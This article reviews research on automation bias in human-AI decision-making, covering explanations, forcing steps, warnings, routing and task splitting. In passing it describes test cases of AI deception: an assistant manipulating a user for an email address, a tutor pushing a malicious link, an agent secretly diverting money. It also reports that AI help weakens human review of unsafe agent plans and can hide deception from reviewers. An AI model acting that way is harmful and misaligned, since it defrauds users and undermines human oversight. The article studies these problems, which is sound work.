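Even when developers make a model's errors easier to predict, some wrong answers will still reach the person who decides. Researchers have therefore tried adding explanations, making people think before they see the answer, warning them about doubtful answers and giving them only part of the work. Each remedy assumes a different reason why people accept wrong advice.

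A remedy that makes people more sceptical of all advice can cause more errors than it prevents. In the earlier example of 30 disagreements, a warning that makes the person reject another fifth of both the right and the wrong advice prevents two errors and causes four. A useful remedy has to reduce acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice, especially when the AI is usually right.

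### Explanations

Showing people the reasons for an AI's answer should help them catch errors, because bad reasons should give a wrong answer away. Early studies don't establish this, although people with explanations outperformed people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people, and people can gain from such an AI just by agreeing with it more often. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51%, the AI 87% and the team 75%.

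Their own experiment, published in 2021 and later reanalysed by other researchers, used book reviews, beer reviews and logic questions. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so agreeing with it more often would not help much. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted words supporting the AI's answer in the reviews and gave a short written argument for the logic questions.

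Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, participants scored 88% when shown an explanation of the AI's answer and 89% when shown only its confidence. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more willing to accept it whether or not it was correct, so accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong.

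Bansal and colleagues also tried having the software highlight evidence for both possible answers when the AI's confidence was below its median. These 25 reviews contained seven of the AI's eight errors. Participants agreed with the AI less often on these reviews, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The AI was right on the other 18, so participants still had to work out which seven answers to reject. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either, although participants tended to rate them as more useful.

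Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of these errors were easy for unaided people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explain such results differently. Checking an explanation of a review takes about as much effort as judging the review, so people have little reason to check. People should be more willing to check when an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

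They tested this with 731 people and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. The explanation was a line from the start to the AI's chosen exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were the hardest to solve alone, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers. Their overall accuracy also rose, which would be unlikely if they had simply rejected more of the AI's advice, right or wrong.

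The explanation's format also affected how often people accepted wrong answers. When the explanation gave the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers as often as they did with no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent, as expected if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

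A line through a maze is more informative than most explanations. Anyone who follows the line to an exit without crossing a wall knows the answer is right, whereas highlighted words in a review don't prove that an answer is right. The researchers also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible fault, while a real model can give a plausible argument for a wrong answer. And software that can turn the line blue in the right place has already found the error, so it could withhold the answer instead. The maze studies are good evidence that explanations help when people can check them quickly, as they can with links to the passages behind a legal recommendation. The studies could also help explain why the 2024 meta-analysis found no average benefit from explanations, because most explanations may not make checking much easier.

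### Making people think first

If people accept wrong answers because they don't stop to think, software could make them stop. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and a pause before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three with 199 online workers. One required participants to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third made them click a button to see it.

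Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested and explained replacements, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The figures for meals on which the AI was right are approximate because they are calculated from the other two rows.

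| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right | About 40% | About 72% | About 67% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers, and the share of people who followed the AI's mistake fell from 64% to 48%. But people given these steps still did much worse than people with no AI. The steps also seem to have made people less likely to follow correct advice, which cancelled out most of the benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the experiment the same way.

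Whether a forcing step is worthwhile therefore depends on the AI's accuracy. On these figures, it raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with other systems, forcing steps would raise overall accuracy when the AI was right less than about 80% of the time and lower it when the AI was right more often. An organisation might still want them with a very accurate AI if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

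The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, described earlier, also found no sign that answering first helps people choose when to follow the AI.

Forcing steps take effort. Participants rated the versions with them as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but did not trust or like them significantly less. People who trusted or liked their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that picks the design users say they prefer could therefore end up with one that helps them catch fewer errors.

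Forcing steps may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 2% of the time without forcing steps and 11% of the time with them. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove.

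### Warning doctors about doubtful answers

A warning can show people where to look for errors, while explanations and forcing steps leave people to find them on their own. Cabrera and colleagues' one-line warnings helped people because the researchers already knew which types of item the AI got wrong, but nobody knows this for every diagnosis a chatbot might suggest.

Qazi and colleagues tried to produce warnings automatically in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also received a nudge, a prompt that leaves people free to decide.

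The nudge had two parts. The first gave doctors ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that they would have realistic expectations. The second gave an accuracy rating for each recommendation, as a number and a coloured traffic light, to draw attention to doubtful recommendations. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is fairly good evidence that the nudge helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In the researchers' earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points, so the nudge might recover about half of that loss, although the two trials used different doctors and recommendations.

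The nudge's general accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can change how much doctors trust ChatGPT but not help them decide which answers to reject. The nudge's traffic light can help them decide if it is red for wrong answers and green for right ones. The trial tested both parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

The 7.6 points are also an average over all six cases. If the nudge had no effect on the three cases without planted errors, it raised scores on the other three by about 15 points. If it also made doctors doubt good recommendations, the gain on the other three must have been larger. The average alone cannot show whether doctors got better at telling good advice from bad or just became more cautious.

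With a traffic light, the doctor doesn't have to find the error, because other models have already rated the answer, but this works only if those models notice the error. They may catch planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes, because different models tend to fail on the same questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of the models Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. If the rating models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green, and the doctor may trust the wrong answer more than without a light.

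### Sending doubtful cases to people

One advantage of the deferral systems described earlier, also known as routing systems, is that people can't be misled by an AI answer they never see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested deferral on fact-checking at Google DeepMind. The test set was 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, which careful human raters had labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed.

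The AI was 87.7% accurate, while the majority vote of several people was 80.6% accurate. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were 71.3% accurate and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave people help on the sentences that the AI doubted. Seeing the AI's search results and quotations from websites, without its reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without it, not a significant difference. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the AI was right but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

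Routing combined with this evidence reached 91.3%, the best result in the study. Some of the gain over 89.3% may come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. By a later round, unaided individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped. Showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence now made people less accurate overall, so help that benefits beginners can hinder people who have learned to do the task well.

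Routing also leaves some errors unchecked. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and about 111 of those were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The AI was more confident on the other 125, so no person would have checked them.

### When routing adds almost nothing

Xu and colleagues tested whether routing works on a wider range of tasks. They collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets, covering expert knowledge, fact-finding, long texts, reasoning puzzles and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and 420 people recruited online also gave answers. The researchers left one dataset out of the routing tests because the AI got 98.3% of it right.

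On the 952 test questions from the other eight datasets, a majority vote of people scored 49.9% and the AI scored 68.9%. The best routing rules scored 69.3%, which is about four more right answers than the AI alone. A perfect router would also have got the 8.9% of questions that only people got right, scoring about 78%. The best rules achieved only about a twentieth of that possible gain.

They failed because the AI's confidence poorly predicted where people would do better. On the three deception datasets, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Yet deception was one of the areas where people could add the most. In one dataset, people caught attempts at social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation to get a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links.

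Routing questions by their content might work better than routing them by the AI's confidence. Shi and colleagues tested this in a follow-up study that included some of the same researchers. Their router found more of the cases where people were right than one based on how consistently the AI answered, but it also replaced more of the AI's right answers. Across 260 combinations of datasets and methods, even the best routing rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

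The study by Xu and colleagues was also too small to show whether a gain of 0.4 points was real. They had planned for a gain like the 1.6 points in the fact-checking study. If the true gain were 0.4 points, a study of this size would find a significant result only about 5.4% of the time, compared with 5% at the usual threshold if there were no gain at all. The result therefore neither establishes nor rules out a small benefit.

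The two studies differ mainly in how well people answered the questions on which the AI had low confidence. In the fact-checking study, people beat the AI on those questions by almost 11 points. On the 122 test questions that Xu and colleagues selected for low confidence, a majority vote of people scored 35.2% and the AI scored 37.7%. Low confidence there often meant that a question was hard for everyone, so passing it to a person helped little.

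### Showing more than one answer

A single recommendation may stop people from considering alternatives. Xu and colleagues therefore showed another group of people the AI's two most likely answers to those 122 questions, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI alone.

| | Unaided | With two candidate answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
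| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 |

The 17.4-point gain was significant, but the 5.3-point gain was not. Two candidate answers helped people recognise a right answer, but there was little sign that they helped people catch a wrong one. Xu and colleagues see this as over-reliance, noting that people adopted an AI suggestion in 61% of cases where its main answer was wrong. However, many of those people might have been wrong anyway, and accuracy on these questions did not fall, so the results do not show that the suggestions did overall harm.

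Unaided people were right on fewer than a fifth of the questions that the AI got wrong, so there were few correct answers that its help could turn into wrong ones. Shi and colleagues tested a similar method on tasks where unaided people were right more often on such questions. They showed people three candidate answers in random order, without the AI's confidence. On questions that the model got wrong when working alone, the accuracy of a majority vote of three people fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On questions the model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so some of the difference may have other causes.

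People often missed the right answer even when the AI listed it. When the AI's top answer was wrong but one of its other two was right, only 11% of the people who chose a listed answer picked the right one on a set of questions about AI lies, and only 16% did on a set about emotional conversations. People did not know which answer the AI ranked first, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. The AI's top answer may also have seemed more plausible to them.

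### Splitting up the task

Xu and colleagues also tried dividing the work within each question. GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them, and passed those with less than 80% confidence to a person, so that people would work only where the AI needed help. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. The table gives results for the 122 low-confidence questions, using majority votes.

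| Type of question | Number | Human alone | AI alone | Split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding by web search | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Spotting deception | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |

Splitting worked best on questions that combine separate facts, because a person could look up each fact independently. On long stories, splitting did much better than people alone, but the AI passed almost nothing to people, so the improvement came from the AI. The 18% on very hard questions reflects only two right answers.

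The failure on deception shows what can go wrong when an AI decides which part of a task a person sees. In one conversation, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned this conversation into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini wrote 14 questions about spreadsheets and payments and answered them all itself. A person who had read either conversation in full would have had a chance to notice the deception.

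Splitting science questions into parts failed for a different reason. These questions often required combining several pieces of specialist knowledge, which the online participants probably lacked, and the AI sometimes answered every part confidently and wrongly. The comparison with people working alone is also doubtful because the correct option always came first in the list. The exact percentages mean little with so few questions of each type, but the complete failure on deception has a clear cause that better instructions might fix.

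Shi and colleagues revised the method so that the AI had to explain how each part related to the overall goal. People's accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions the AI got right, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions it got wrong. On one dataset, the AI had already filled in 96% of the answers for the individual parts, so people were again mostly reviewing its work and risked accepting its mistakes.

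### Rules that rely on a human reviewer

Requiring a person to approve an AI's decisions is a safeguard only if that person stops some of the bad ones. Shi and colleagues found that help from an AI can weaken this safeguard. In one task, people judged whether plans for an AI agent were safe. They judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans correctly without help, 81.2% with the candidate answers, and 84.9% with the split task. Their accuracy on safe plans rose with help, which suggests that help made them readier to approve plans in general. Their overall score could therefore improve even though they approved more unsafe plans.

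Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

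Making people aware that AI can be wrong is unlikely to be enough. Neither the AI course in Qazi and colleagues' first trial nor the instruction to verify in Skitka's flight simulator fully protected people from wrong outputs. Changing the information people receive has better support, particularly giving them evidence they can check quickly, but even these changes worked only on some tasks or for less practised people.

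A rule could instead require evidence that reviewers catch errors. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. At the rates Shi and colleagues found, reviewers would correct about 37 if they worked without the AI's suggestions, but only about 21 if they saw its candidate answers. Both arrangements would satisfy a rule that only required human approval, because a person makes the final decision in each. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know how often reviewers correct wrong outputs, how often they overturn right ones, and how they would have done on the same cases without the AI.

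Requiring a person to review everything may also be a poor use of their time. In the fact-checking study, people who rated every sentence were less accurate than the AI, but using their answers on the 15% of sentences where the AI was least confident, and the AI's answers on the rest, was more accurate than either alone. Under a rule that allowed this, people would still need to check a random sample of the cases left to the AI, because those cases contained more than half of its errors.
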